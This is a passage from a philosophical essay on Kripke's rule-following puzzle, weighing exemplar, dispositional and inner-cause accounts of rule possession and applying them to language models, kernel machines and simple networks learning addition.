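Exemplar models have also been useful for studying language models, since psychologists can compare the exemplar models' predictions with a network's choices. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, point out that earlier researchers had often taken a model's correct grammar with new words as a sign of rules. But rules and analogies predict the same behaviour where a pattern is highly regular, so correct answers there don't show which the model used.

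They therefore chose a pattern that is partly irregular. English turns adjectives into nouns with *-ity* or *-ness*. Adjectives ending in *-able* usually take *-ity* (*availability*) and those ending in *-ish* take *-ness* (*selfishness*), but those ending in *-ive* and *-ous* can take either. The researchers invented 50 adjectives for each of these four endings, such as *friquish* and *cormasive*, and checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns appeared in the training data of GPT-J, an older language model whose training text is public. They then recorded which noun GPT-J assigned a higher probability, using twelve wordings of the question.

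For comparison, they fitted two simpler models to adjectives and nouns from the same training text. One extracts rules and ranks them by reliability. The other is Nosofsky's exemplar model, applied to the sounds of words. Each had two versions, one that counted each distinct word once and one that counted every occurrence.

The rule and exemplar models made identical predictions on *-able* and *-ish*, as expected. On *-ous*, the exemplar model that counted occurrences matched 70.3% of GPT-J's choices, compared with 65.7% for the better rule model. On *-ive*, the figures were 68.8% and 66.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

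The two approaches predict different nouns for the invented word *pepulative*. The most reliable rule for words in *-tive* adds *-ity*. The exemplar model gives more weight to close neighbours such as *manipulative*, and the training text contains *manipulativeness* 1,544 times but *manipulativity* only 26 times. The exemplar model that counts occurrences therefore selects *pepulativeness*, as does GPT-J.

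A second test used real words. The researchers argued that if GPT-J handled *-ish* by a rule, it should be equally confident about common and rare nouns in *-ishness*. They compared nouns occurring more than a hundred times with nouns occurring ten times or fewer. GPT-J was more confident about the common ones for every ending and every wording, and the difference was larger for endings that can form nouns in either of two ways. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J handles none of these endings by rule.

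The conclusion seems stronger than the evidence. The frequency effect counts against theories in which regular forms are never stored, but a learner could have a rule and also remember the words it meets most often. Someone who can add is quicker with 7 + 5 than with 68 + 57, but that does not show that she lacks a rule for addition. The invented words are a better test of how GPT-J extends its knowledge, and on those the exemplar model had a modest lead but missed about three choices in ten.

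English also has no rule that settles whether the noun from *cormasive* should be *cormasivity* or *cormasiveness*. The study therefore shows most clearly what GPT-J does when there is no exact rule to learn, and the model may behave differently on arithmetic, which does have exact rules.

The researchers also asked 22 English speakers about the same invented adjectives. The exemplar model that counted each word once matched their choices best, on 76% of the *-ive* words and 64% of the *-ous* words. GPT-J matched 63.2% and 50.3%, and the larger GPT-4 matched 44% and 40%. People's choices seem to depend on how many different words follow a pattern, while the two language models' choices seem to depend on how often particular words appeared in their training data. If this is right, people and language models may both rely on cases here but store them differently.

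### Which documents help with reasoning

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Laura Ruis and colleagues (2024) looked for stored cases more directly. They studied two language models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, using a sample of 2.5 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) from the models' training text. For each document in the sample, they estimated how much a model's answer to a question would have changed if that document had counted for more in training.

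The documents that most influenced a factual answer often contained that answer, and different facts depended on mostly different documents. The reasoning questions were simple mathematical tasks, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For the reasoning questions, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results. They often showed how to solve such a problem, using a formula or computer code, and a document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others that used different numbers.

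This is evidence against the idea that the models looked up answers or averaged nearby ones, but it is not decisive, because the sample left out most of the training text and the estimates of influence are approximate. A defender of cases can also point out that a worked solution is itself a case, and that the models may have stored cases of methods instead of results. Other researchers have found that arithmetic in language models rests on many separate heuristics, which would fit this defence. But the defence changes what counts as similar. Two slope problems with no numbers in common must now count as similar because the same method solves both.

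### Is every trained network a comparison with its examples?

Pedro Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, offers a mathematical argument for the view that would cover nearly all neural networks. A kernel machine is a method that stores its training examples and answers a new question by comparing it with each of them:

output(*x*) = *b* + *a*₁*K*(*x*, *x*₁) + *a*₂*K*(*x*, *x*₂) + … + *a*ₙ*K*(*x*, *x*ₙ).

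Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the training examples, *K* measures the similarity of two inputs, each *a* is the weight given to an example, and *b* is a constant. Domingos writes that such a machine "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction".

The argument concerns networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce error. At each step, every training example changes the weights by an amount that depends on the network's error on it. This also changes the output for a new input *x*, and changes it more if that output depends on the weights in the same way as the output for the example does. Domingos uses this shared dependence as the measure of similarity. To calculate it, one works out how much a small change in each weight would alter the output for *x* and the output for the example, multiplies the two figures for each weight, and adds up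 the products. The network's final output for *x* is its output before training plus the effects of every example over the whole of training, which amount to a weighted sum of the similarities between *x* and the training examples.

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, criticise the step from this formula to a kernel machine. A kernel machine gives each example a fixed importance, but in Domingos's formula the importance of an example depends on the new input, so his result is better described as a series of kernel machines than as a single one. It also assumes infinitely small training steps, and they find that steps of realistic size introduce significant errors. They then derive an exact version for networks that sort inputs into classes, so their criticism repairs the result more than it refutes it. Guo, He and Morel (2026),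 in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend the formula to the training methods that engineers use, which take random batches of examples. They stress that the measure of similarity changes during training, so the network also learns what to treat as similar.

A larger difficulty is that Domingos's formula explains how the training examples led to an output but leaves open how the network computes it. Calculating an output with the formula requires all the training examples and a record of the weights throughout training, and a trained network neither keeps nor uses these.

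In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) trained a small network on rows of 64 positions, two of them marked, to report whether a particular position near the middle lay between the marks or on one of them. After training on 1,024 examples, the network was right about all 2,016 possible rows. Comparing rows by ordinary distance would not have worked, because two rows equally far from a third can have different answers. They trained the network by plain gradient descent, as Domingos's theorem requires, and concluded that it had found an exact method.

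Courtois and colleagues also trained a larger network to fill in the outlines of shapes. Its answers overlapped with the correct ones by 99.8% on ordinary test shapes, but by only 51% on a much more complicated shape. Courtois and colleagues take this failure to support Domingos's view that networks only interpolate between known examples. But the failure can't follow from the theorem alone, since the theorem also applies to the network that got every row right.

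### When the similarity measure does the work

An even simpler network shows that little about rules follows from the theorem. It multiplies the first number by one weight and the second by another, and adds the results. Courtois and colleagues show that for this kind of network, Domingos's measure of similarity never changes during training and his formula is exact. The similarity of two pairs of numbers is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers.

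Suppose both weights start at zero and the only training examples are 1 + 0 = 1 and 0 + 1 = 1. Training brings both weights to 1, and in the kernel formula each example has an importance of 1. The similarity of 68 + 57 to the first example is 68 × 1 + 57 × 0 = 68, and its similarity to the second is 57. Multiplying each similarity by its example's importance and adding the results gives 68 + 57 = 125. The same calculation gives the right answer for every other pair of numbers, however large.

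The two stored sums, the measure of similarity and the instruction to combine them amount to a rule for addition, written in an unusual way, because they are a finite specification that fixes the right answer for every pair. A defender of cases could reply that two stored sums and a measure of similarity have produced the whole of addition. But the stored sums contribute very little, since replacing them with 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 1 = 5 leads training to the same two weights and the same answers. The measure also differs from ordinary likeness, since it makes 6,800 + 0 exactly 6,800 times as similar to 1 + 0 as 1 + 0 is to itself.

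The same thing happens on a smaller scale with the mushrooms. If the learner pays more attention to colour, so that a colour mismatch counts as 0.1 and any other mismatch as 0.5, the probability that the new mushroom is poisonous rises from 0.75 to about 0.88. If a colour mismatch counts as 0 and any other as 1, the probability rises to 1, and she will judge every red mushroom poisonous and every brown one edible. She still stores four mushrooms and compares new ones with them, but she now sorts exactly as someone with the rule "red ones are poisonous" would.

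So a similarity measure good enough to give every right answer amounts to the rule, or to most of it. But we can still distinguish relying on a rule from relying on cases. The choice for *pepulative* depended on which words were stored and how often they had occurred, and a different but equally correct stock of English words could have reversed it. The more a learner's new answers would change if we swapped its cases for other correct ones, the more it is relying on its particular cases.

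The defender may reply that the adder doesn't know the measure and that her mind just happens to compare things that way. That may be true, but the defender has then conceded that she needs more than cases, and still hasn't said which comparison her mind makes. Nelson Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972) that any two things are alike in some respects and unlike in others, so calling them similar tells us little until we specify the respects. Someone who means quus can treat all sums with a number of 57 or more as alike in the respect that matters, and as unlike all the smaller ones. The adder's 3,249 sums fit that comparison too.

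## Rule possession as a disposition to answer

The adder's 3,249 sums fit quaddition as well as they fit addition, but there are also facts about how she would have answered sums she hasn't done. If someone had asked her for 68 + 57 last week, she would have said 125, while somebody who meant quus would presumably have said 5. According to dispositionalism, this is the difference between them, and having the rule for addition means being disposed to answer questions of the form "*x* + *y* = ?" with the sum.

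A disposition is a readiness to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, as a glass is disposed to shatter when struck. An object can have a disposition whatever it does (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dispositions*, 2006), so a glass that never leaves the cupboard is still fragile. Similarly, the adder can be disposed to give the right answer to sums that nobody ever asks her.

### Ryle and Horwich

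Gilbert Ryle gave a classic defence of this kind of view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he argued against the idea that doing something intelligently means first consulting a rule and then acting on it. People can consult a rule intelligently or stupidly, so to do so intelligently they would first need to consult another rule, and so on, and nobody would ever get started. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is a disposition, which a person may have without being able to recite any instructions.

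The disposition Ryle had in mind is more like hardness than like a reflex, which shows itself in only one way. A hard object resists bending, makes a sharp noise when struck, and hurts people who walk into it. Knowing how to add also shows itself in many ways. The adder gives answers, but she also notices when a bill is wrong, rechecks a column that looks odd, and can see that 68 + 57 must be more than 100 before she has worked it out. A child who has only learned to chant some sums can do little of this. Owens (2014) argues that Ryle was not a behaviourist, though people often call him one, and defends a related view that also counts dispositions to think and feel. On that view, the adder's surprise if someone told her that the answer was 5 would be part of her grasp of addition.

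A deviant rule is harder to hide the more ways a disposition can show itself. Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, imagines a foreman telling a bricklayer to add bricks to a stack two at a time. If the bricklayer takes this to mean two at a time up to 1,000 and four at a time after that, he may object straight away, because he cannot carry four bricks. Blackburn thinks that a person who secretly follows a deviant rule but is otherwise like everyone else is a theorist's fiction. This is convincing for a rule that changes at 57 or 1,000, but less so for one that changes at numbers too large to affect anybody's life.

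Paul Horwich developed a systematic version of dispositionalism in *Meaning* (1998). People do countless things with a word, and Horwich looks for a basic tendency that helps explain all of them. For "and", it is roughly the tendency to accept "*p* and *q*" if and only if one accepts both *p* and *q*. For "plus", a natural candidate would be a tendency to accept two equations:

*x* + 0 = *x*

*x* + (*y* + 1) = (*x* + *y*) + 1.

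Together these equations determine every sum of whole numbers, because repeatedly adding 1 to 0 reaches any *y*. Quaddition violates the equation for *y* + 1. Since 10 quus 56 is 66, the equation requires 10 quus 57 to be 67, but it is 5.

A sceptic will point out that the adder has accepted only finitely many instances of these equations. Horwich replies that critics ask too much of a theory of meaning when they expect a description of someone's tendencies to yield all the right answers. Once a tendency gives the adder's word the meaning *plus*, he argues, it follows trivially that the word stands for addition, for large numbers as well as small ones. That seems fair, but it doesn't answer the sceptic's question of why this tendency gives the word that meaning and not a quus-like one.

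### Sums too large for anyone

Kripke objects that a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that the adder would die before she finished reading them, so she would not answer every sum correctly if asked. Kripke therefore redefines quus so that it agrees with addition for every pair of numbers small enough for her to be disposed to add them, and gives 5 for the rest. Her dispositions then fit both addition and quus, just as her past sums did.

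Blackburn answers with the example of a brittle glass, which could break at infinitely many places and times and on infinitely many surfaces. It would break if someone banged it on a rock on Alpha Centauri, even if it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, the adder has an answer she would accept for any huge sum. It is the answer she would reach by repeating, enough times, procedures she is disposed to use, even though she would never repeat them that often.

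Any disposition might fail in circumstances nobody has tested, so this possibility gives no special reason to distrust a person's disposition to add correctly. Someone might suspect, for example, that she is disposed to say 3 + 5 = 8 only when this is not a step in some gigantic calculation. Blackburn compares this to suspecting that a glass is not brittle but "shmittle", meaning that it breaks when struck except in some circumstances nobody has tried.

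In 2015 Paul Boghossian argued that a person's disposition to add differs from a glass's disposition to break. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and remain unchanged, but the person might need a brain the size of the universe to answer the largest sums. She would then no longer be the finite creature whose dispositions we were asking about. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't show that she has the potential to be world champion.

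Jared Warren's version of dispositionalism, which he published in 2020, avoids the giant brain. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, gives a clear account of it. Warren says that a person has a *composite* disposition to give an answer if that answer would result from a series of linked dispositions, each of which she has. Guardo imagines someone so slow that he would die before reaching the fourteenth column of

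714,231,723,055,439 + 231,135,230,349,825.

The digits in that column are 1 and 3, and he is perfectly able to add 1 and 3.

This seems to answer Boghossian, at least for addition. Someone adding on paper faces only two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 at each step, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible situations. She can already handle each one, and a longer sum takes more paper and time but no greater mental capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia also objects that Blackburn cannot mention "procedures", because using a procedure is already following a rule. But we can describe the 200 dispositions as ways of responding to marks on paper, without calling them steps in adding. This assumes that she would treat the ten-millionth column as she treats the tenth, but doubting that amounts to suspecting that she is shmittle.

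### The adder who never carries

Warren accepts that his reply works only if he can also explain mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry. For 19 + 19, he adds 9 and 9 to get 18, writes down 8 and forgets the 1, then adds 1 and 1 to get 2, so his answer is 28. Most people would say that Smith is trying to add and doing it badly. But if what he means depends only on the answers he is disposed to give, he must mean a different function, addition without carrying, and he is computing it perfectly.

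The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses in which an answer to Smith's question "19 + 19 = ?" can be correct. In the arithmetical sense, 38 is correct because it is the sum of 19 and 19, whatever Smith thinks. In the second sense, 38 is correct if Smith uses "+" to mean addition. Kripke's objection concerns whether Smith's dispositions can make it true that he means addition.

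Blackburn replies that we should also consider Smith's dispositions to withdraw answers. If Smith counts out two piles of 19 beans, finds 38 beans and crosses out his answer of 28, this suggests he meant addition. For Blackburn, a person means the function that fits the answers he would give and keep after investigating. If Smith looks at the beans and still insists on 28, it is much less clear that he is making a mistake about addition.

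Warren deals with mistakes by setting three conditions on the dispositions that fix meaning:

- The situation must be *normal*, which means that nothing inside or outside the person is interfering with her general cognitive functioning.
- The disposition must be *general*, so that she gives the answer in the overwhelming majority of such situations.
- The answer must be *stable*, so that other answers become a vanishing proportion of the total as she checks and rechecks.

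The adder means addition if her dispositions to give the sum meet these conditions.

Warren's conditions work well for an adder who makes mistakes when drunk or exhausted. They help less with Smith, who fails to carry even when sober and rested, and gets 28 every time he checks. On these conditions alone, Smith seems to mean addition without carrying. Warren could accept that result, or he could draw on Blackburn's example of the beans to avoid it.

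The main objection to Warren's account is that it is circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the adder must not only give the sum in normal situations; the sum must also be the *correct* answer for her. If she meant one of the infinitely many functions other than addition, some of the sums she gave while steady and clear-headed would be mistakes. It is hard to see how a description of normal situations could rule out all of these functions without including the fact that she means addition.

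Warren's description does not mention meaning, and he decides what counts as interference by appealing to the circumstances in which human cognition evolved. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, gives the example of oxygen. People would answer differently without it, so its presence affects their answers, but nobody would say that oxygen interferes with thinking. Warren can reply that humans evolved in air containing oxygen. Berg is not sure how persuasive this reply is, but does not pursue the point.

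Berg's objection to the stability condition is more ingenious. The adder might try 68 + 57 again and again and say 125 every time, yet mean a function that requires 5 on every prime-numbered attempt and the sum on all the others. She would then be wrong on every prime-numbered attempt. But primes make up 25 of the first 100 numbers and less than 8% of the first million, and their share keeps falling towards zero. The proportion of her answers that are wrong would therefore also fall towards zero, so the stability condition cannot rule the function out.

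Guardo instead asks why the adder's dispositions to answer when sober, and not her dispositions to answer when drunk, fix what she means. She has both sets of dispositions now, and the question remains even if the sober ones match addition perfectly. Warren can't say that the sober answers are the right ones, because the adder's dispositions are supposed to explain which answers are right.

A dispositionalist could point out that she corrects her drunken answers the next morning and keeps the corrections. If she "corrects" a sober answer while drunk, she reverses that in the morning. Her sober dispositions therefore help explain what happens to her other answers, much as Horwich's basic tendency explains the rest of a word's use. This gives the dispositionalist a reason to favour her sober dispositions, though Guardo could still ask why the answers that survive correction should count.

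### What she will say and what she should say

Kripke's other objection is that we can learn from someone's dispositions only what she will say, not what she should say. Suppose the adder is tired and about to forget a carry. We could predict from a full description of her dispositions that she will say 115. But if she wants to use "+" as she always has, she should say 125. A glass that fails to shatter when struck has behaved unexpectedly, but it has not done anything wrong. Kripke thinks a theory that treats her answers the same way leaves out the difference between a wrong answer and an unexpected one.

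The dispositionalist can reply that the "should" depends on what the speaker wants. If her dispositions make "+" stand for addition, then 125 is the true answer, and anyone who wants to give the true answer should say it. Guardo accepts a conditional "should" of this kind, and notes that dispositionalists do too. On this reply, the dispositionalist only has to explain which function the speaker means, and doesn't need a further fact that requires her to say 125 regardless of what she wants.

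Blackburn thinks dispositions can provide the standards for selecting the function somebody means, and that they must, because an entire community's dispositions are as finite as one person's. But he agrees with Kripke that dispositions do not explain what it is to be faithful to a rule one already has.

### Addition as the more natural function

In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), David Lewis defends what he calls the naive solution to the problem of choosing between functions that fit all of someone's dispositions. On this view, adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding means starting to do something different. Nothing in the adder amounts to an intention to do something different, so she means addition.

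The naive solution needs an account of what counts as "the same way". Lewis thinks some properties are objectively more natural than others, whatever words people use. On his view, when several meanings fit a person's use of a word, she means the most natural one. Addition is not perfectly natural, but quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", because it is defined one way for small numbers and another for large ones.

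Lewis needs the claim that naturalness does not depend on our words. Consider a function "plux", which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and one more than the sum otherwise. If we start with addition, we need an extra clause to define plux, but we also need one to define addition if we start with plux, because addition gives one less than plux when either number is 57 or more. Lewis therefore has to say that addition is the simpler function whichever we start with. For colours and other physical properties, he can appeal to the laws of nature, which involve natural properties. But Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and functions on numbers, and this looks like a serious gap.

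Another objection is that the adder knows immediately that 125 fits what she means by "+", without comparing functions to see which is most natural. This objection is less worrying, because people can know that there is water in a glass without knowing anything about hydrogen. Lewis was explaining what makes her meaning definite, and she may not need to know that explanation to know what she means.

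### Machines that break down

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (pages 32 to 35), Kripke separately discusses the suggestion that it is easier to say which function a machine computes, since a calculator presumably adds because of how it works. "Machine" may mean a program, an abstract set of instructions. A program for addition covers every pair of numbers, but the sceptic can reinterpret its symbols as easily as the adder's word "carry". "Machine" may also mean a physical object, but every physical object is finite and can break down. When gears slip or wires melt, the machine gives a different output or none at all, so which function it computes depends on what counts as a breakdown.

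Kripke expanded this argument in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) explains from a transcript. A machine malfunctions when it does not do what it is supposed to do, so malfunctioning is not a physical property like weight or temperature. We can say only that a machine malfunctions *as* a machine running a particular program. The same melted wire may be a fault in an adding machine and a working part of a machine for something else. People usually determine which program a machine is supposed to run by finding out what its designer intended. Kripke imagines a machine that fell from the sky, with no designer to ask, and Burgess observes that no human designed our brains either.

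Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, makes the same point with a device that carries pulses of electricity along a wire. Three pulses in give three pulses out, so the device seems to compute the identity function, which returns every number unchanged. But it can't carry more than ten pulses, and if it receives more, nothing comes out. Since *n* pulses stand for the number *n*, no pulses stand for 0. The device therefore also fits "quidentity", a function that returns numbers up to ten unchanged and gives 0 for any larger number. Whether its output for eleven pulses is an error depends on which function it is computing.

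Edward Stabler invented the device in reply to Kripke. In *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987), he argued that the standard account of physical computation can avoid Kripke's criticisms without circular reasoning. According to Ramos-Díaz, Stabler holds that physical laws guarantee that the pulses get through if the wire works normally and nothing interferes. Ramos-Díaz replies that physics can explain why the wire stops carrying pulses, but it can't establish whether the wire has stopped working properly.

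The physics is more helpful than this suggests when a function diverges within the machine's range. A calculator that gave 5 whenever a number reached 57 would need some part that responded differently to such numbers, and an engineer could look for that part. Quidentity needs no extra part, because it diverges from identity exactly where the wire fails. Kripke's argument is therefore strongest at a machine's limits, and a sceptic can always choose a function that diverges there.

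### A network with a bounded input

A trained neural network also has such a limit. Take a language model whose training has finished, so that its weights no longer change. Suppose that it always outputs the token with the highest score, so that the same input always leads to the same output. Suppose also that it has 100,000 possible tokens and can take at most 1,000,000 of them at once. The number of inputs of the full length is

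100,000^(1,000,000) = (10^5)^(1,000,000) = 10^(5,000,000).

Shorter inputs increase this total by only about one part in 100,000. A finite table with one row for each input would therefore record everything the network is disposed to output, although nobody could write it out because the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

We can redefine quus again so that it agrees with addition for every sum that fits into a million tokens and gives 5 for all others. If each digit takes one token, a sum of two half-million-digit numbers doesn't fit, because the digits leave no room for the plus sign. Even a network that correctly answered every sum it could take as input would match this version of quus as well as it matches addition.

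In one way, a network's dispositions are easier to study than the adder's. We can only guess what she would have said last week, but we can run the network on any sum that fits in its input. This doesn't make Warren's conditions more useful, because the same input always produces the same output, so the network's wrong answers are as stable as its right ones. If we add an instruction to check the answer, the network may withdraw it in the way that interested Blackburn, but the instruction changes the input, so the withdrawal is only another row in the table of inputs and outputs.

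It is also unclear what normal conditions would be for a network, which can't be drunk or tired. The network's training data is probably the nearest thing to the circumstances in which human cognition evolved. But then any sum longer than those in training falls outside normal conditions, so Warren's account doesn't cover the cases we most want to know about.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They compare what a language model gets from training to a disposition, and note that this disposition covers only finitely many types of context because the input is limited. A sceptic can always ask why the same pattern should hold in other contexts. The networks they tested added almost perfectly at the lengths they were trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer sums.

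The limit on input length is sometimes only practical, since engineers can often apply the same weights to longer inputs. If the network's formula is defined for inputs of every length, it fixes an output for every sum, including sums too long for any computer to process. The network would then have a definite function covering infinitely many sums, which is more than Kripke allowed the adder, though that function may well not be addition.

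### When the network can write things down

Now suppose that the network can write to an external memory, such as a file that can always grow, and read it back a little at a time. Each reading still matches one row of the finite table. But the output in that row can now include what to write in the file and where to read next, so it helps determine which row the network uses next. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, works this way, with a finite set of instructions and an unlimited tape.

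For addition, the network needs only 200 rows, one for each combination of two digits and a carry. For each row, it writes a digit, records the new carry and moves one column to the left. Even a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, can add this way if it reads the digits from right to left, because it only has to keep track of the carry.

As Kripke explained in his lecture, finite automata cannot multiply. For example, 10^*n* multiplied by itself is a 1 followed by 2*n* zeros. Once the automaton has read the 1 at the front of each number, it receives only zeros, and it must output another *n* − 1 zeros and then a 1. If it has fewer than *n* states, it repeats a state before the 1 is due. From then on it cycles, producing zeros for ever. With a file for intermediate results, the same network could multiply too.

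So once the network can write without limit, a finite table of dispositions can fix an infinite function. The version of quus that diverges after a million tokens no longer fits, because the network treats the ten-millionth column like the tenth. To compute quus, it would need a row whose output depended on how far along the sum it was, and an experimenter could test all 200 rows to confirm that none did. The network also stays the same size however long the sum becomes, as Blackburn's glass stays the same on Alpha Centauri.

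Barman and colleagues mention a stronger-sounding result about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in 2021 that transformers are Turing complete, meaning they can in principle carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. The proof assumes that the network can store numbers with unlimited precision, which gives it unlimited internal memory that no real network has. Barman and colleagues add that being able to program a network with a procedure does not show that it can learn to follow one.

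No real file can grow for ever either, because disks fill up and fail. A sceptic could define quus to diverge from addition just beyond the largest file the universe could hold. Kripke's argument about breakdowns then applies to the file, as it did to the network's input.

Unlimited memory also does not help with Smith's problem. Suppose one of the 200 rows is wrong, so that when the network adds 8 and 7 with nothing carried in, it writes 5 but does not carry the 1. It will answer 68 + 57 with 115, and will make the same mistake in every sum with 8 over 7 in a column and nothing carried into it. The 200 rows still determine an answer for every pair of numbers, and nothing in the table marks that row as a mistake.

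## Rule possession as one inner cause of many answers

A disposition usually has an underlying cause. A glass breaks when struck because of the way its molecules hold together, and the adder's readiness to answer 125 for 68 + 57 must also depend on something in her. Some philosophers and linguists have looked for the rule in that underlying cause. On their view, she has the rule for addition if the same inner state causes all her answers, so that the state that leads her to answer 125 also leads her to answer 45 for 28 + 17. Someone who had memorised both sums would give the same two answers from two separate causes.

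### Competence and performance

This view took its modern form in linguistics, where the puzzle is how people understand sentences they have never heard. Noam Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, called a speaker's knowledge of a language *competence* and her actual use of it *performance*. Ordinary talk is full of false starts and changes of plan, so it gives only indirect evidence of what a speaker knows. Nearly everyone also has trouble with some grammatical sentences. One of Chomsky's examples is "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up". Under the rules of English, it means the same as the version that begins "I called up the man". Chomsky attributes the awkwardness of such sentences to limits of memory, and to intonation and style, rather than to grammar.

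Chomsky thinks speakers have internalised a generative grammar, an explicit system of rules that assigns a structure to each of infinitely many sentences. They usually can't state these rules, and their beliefs about their own grammar may be false. A grammar also doesn't specify the steps by which anyone produces or understands a sentence. Chomsky treats people's dispositions as evidence for the mental reality underlying them, and denies that the dispositions themselves could be the subject matter of a serious linguistics.

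The distinction between competence and performance easily accounts for the tired adder who answers 115. Her competence is unchanged, but fatigue has spoiled one performance. The dispositionalist had trouble explaining why only her sober answers should count, and not her drunken ones. Chomsky can say that the same competence contributes to both, along with other causes, such as alcohol, that differ between them.

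In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, W. V. Quine (1970) doubted that this talk of internal rules had a clear meaning. He imagined two English grammars, one in the old Latin style and one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen, that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* all the boys' speech, because both describe it truly, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it and can state its rules. Both grammars also fit native speakers' English, but neither guides those speakers, apart from some scraps of schoolwork.

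Chomsky needs rules that guide people who can't state them. Quine agreed that native speakers must have some general habit of building sentences, because nobody learns sentences one by one. He questioned the claim that speakers are guided by one set of rules rather than another that produces the same sentences. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence *ABC* into *AB* and *C*, and another divides it into *A* and *BC*. Asking speakers which division is right doesn't help if we can't explain what the question means. Quine wanted the claim tied to something observable other than the sentences people accept, such as the inferences they are willing to make. He conceded that this might be possible.

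The same doubt arises for sums. One child adds 68 and 57 by starting with the units and carrying. Another adds the tens to get 110, then adds the 15 from the units. A third learned arithmetic in her parents' shop and can't describe how she adds. Her answers fit both methods, and Quine would ask what it means to say that she uses one of them.

### A language of a hundred sentences

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a way to answer such questions, using an invented language small enough to describe completely. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) retell the example in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, their history of the idea that people understand sentences by combining the meanings of words. The language has ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. A sentence is a predicate followed by a name, so there are 100 sentences. If *a* stands for John and *F* means "is bald",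 *Fa* means that John is bald.

We can describe what these sentences mean with a list of 100 axioms, one for each sentence. Or we can use 21 axioms: one for each of the ten names, one for each of the ten predicates, and one saying that a predicate followed by a name is true if the person named has the property the predicate expresses. The 100 axioms all follow from the 21, so both descriptions give every sentence the same meaning. A speaker who uses all 100 sentences correctly fits both descriptions.

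Evans thought there could still be a fact about which description was true of her mind. If she tacitly knows the 21 axioms, she has a separate disposition for each word. By a disposition he meant a state that causes her behaviour, not just a regularity in it. She then uses the same state for *a* whenever she understands any of the ten sentences about John. If she tacitly knows the list instead, she has 100 states, each responsible for a single sentence.

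These two speakers would learn differently. Suppose each has learned only 19 sentences, the ten about John and the nine that call somebody else bald. Those sentences contain every word in the language, so the speaker with a state for each word can already understand the other 81, while the speaker with the list understands none of them. If both then learn that *Fz* means that a newcomer is bald, the first can immediately understand the nine other sentences about the newcomer, but the second must still learn each one.

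They would also lose the language differently. An injury that destroyed the state for *a* would take away all ten sentences about John and leave the other 90. A speaker who had only the list could lose *Fa* and keep *Ga*. So two people who agree about every sentence today can differ in what they would learn later or lose after a stroke, and these are observable differences of the sort Quine wanted.

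Evans did not think such states were beliefs. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a post on a philosopher's blog, quotes Crispin Wright's summary of his reason. A rat that has been sick after eating something will avoid it, and we may casually say it believes the food is poisonous. But a person who believed this might keep the food away from her family, take a little each day to build up resistance, or make herself ill with it to escape an obligation. A belief can serve any number of plans and combine with other beliefs to produce new beliefs. The state behind *a* only helps the speaker use and understand sentences containing *a*. The post concludes that tacit knowledge is not really knowledge, because it has no connection with reasons or justification. Even if that is right about the word "knowledge", Evans has described a difference between having something general and having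 a hundred separate items.

### The same test on sums

Addition works in much the same way. One learner could store all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 separately. Another could store only the 100 sums of two digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, together with a step for carrying, and work out the rest. With perfect memories, both would get all 10,000 right.

Suppose the second learner forgets what 7 above 8 makes. She can no longer do any sum with that column in it. There are 100 sums with 7 above 8 in the units and 100 with it in the tens. One sum, 77 + 88, has it in both places, so she has lost 100 + 100 − 1 = 199 sums. The learner who stored each sum separately loses only one sum by forgetting one entry.

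Which sums she loses can also show how she stores the digit sums. If she keeps one set for the units and another for the tens, she loses only 100 sums when an entry is missing from the units set. If she uses one set for both columns and ignores the order of the digits, so that one entry covers both 7 above 8 and 8 above 7, she loses 396 when that entry is missing.

| What the learner stores | What she forgets | Sums spoiled |
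|---|---|---|
| all 10,000 sums singly | one sum | 1 |
| separate digit sums for units and tens | 7 above 8 in the units | 100 |
| one set of digit sums | 7 above 8 | 199 |
| one set, ignoring the order of the digits | 7 with 8 | 396 |

Only the last of these losses would stop her from answering 68 + 57, unless that was the one sum the memoriser forgot. If she lost the carrying step instead, she would get 4,500 sums wrong, because 45 of the 100 pairs of unit digits add up to ten or more.

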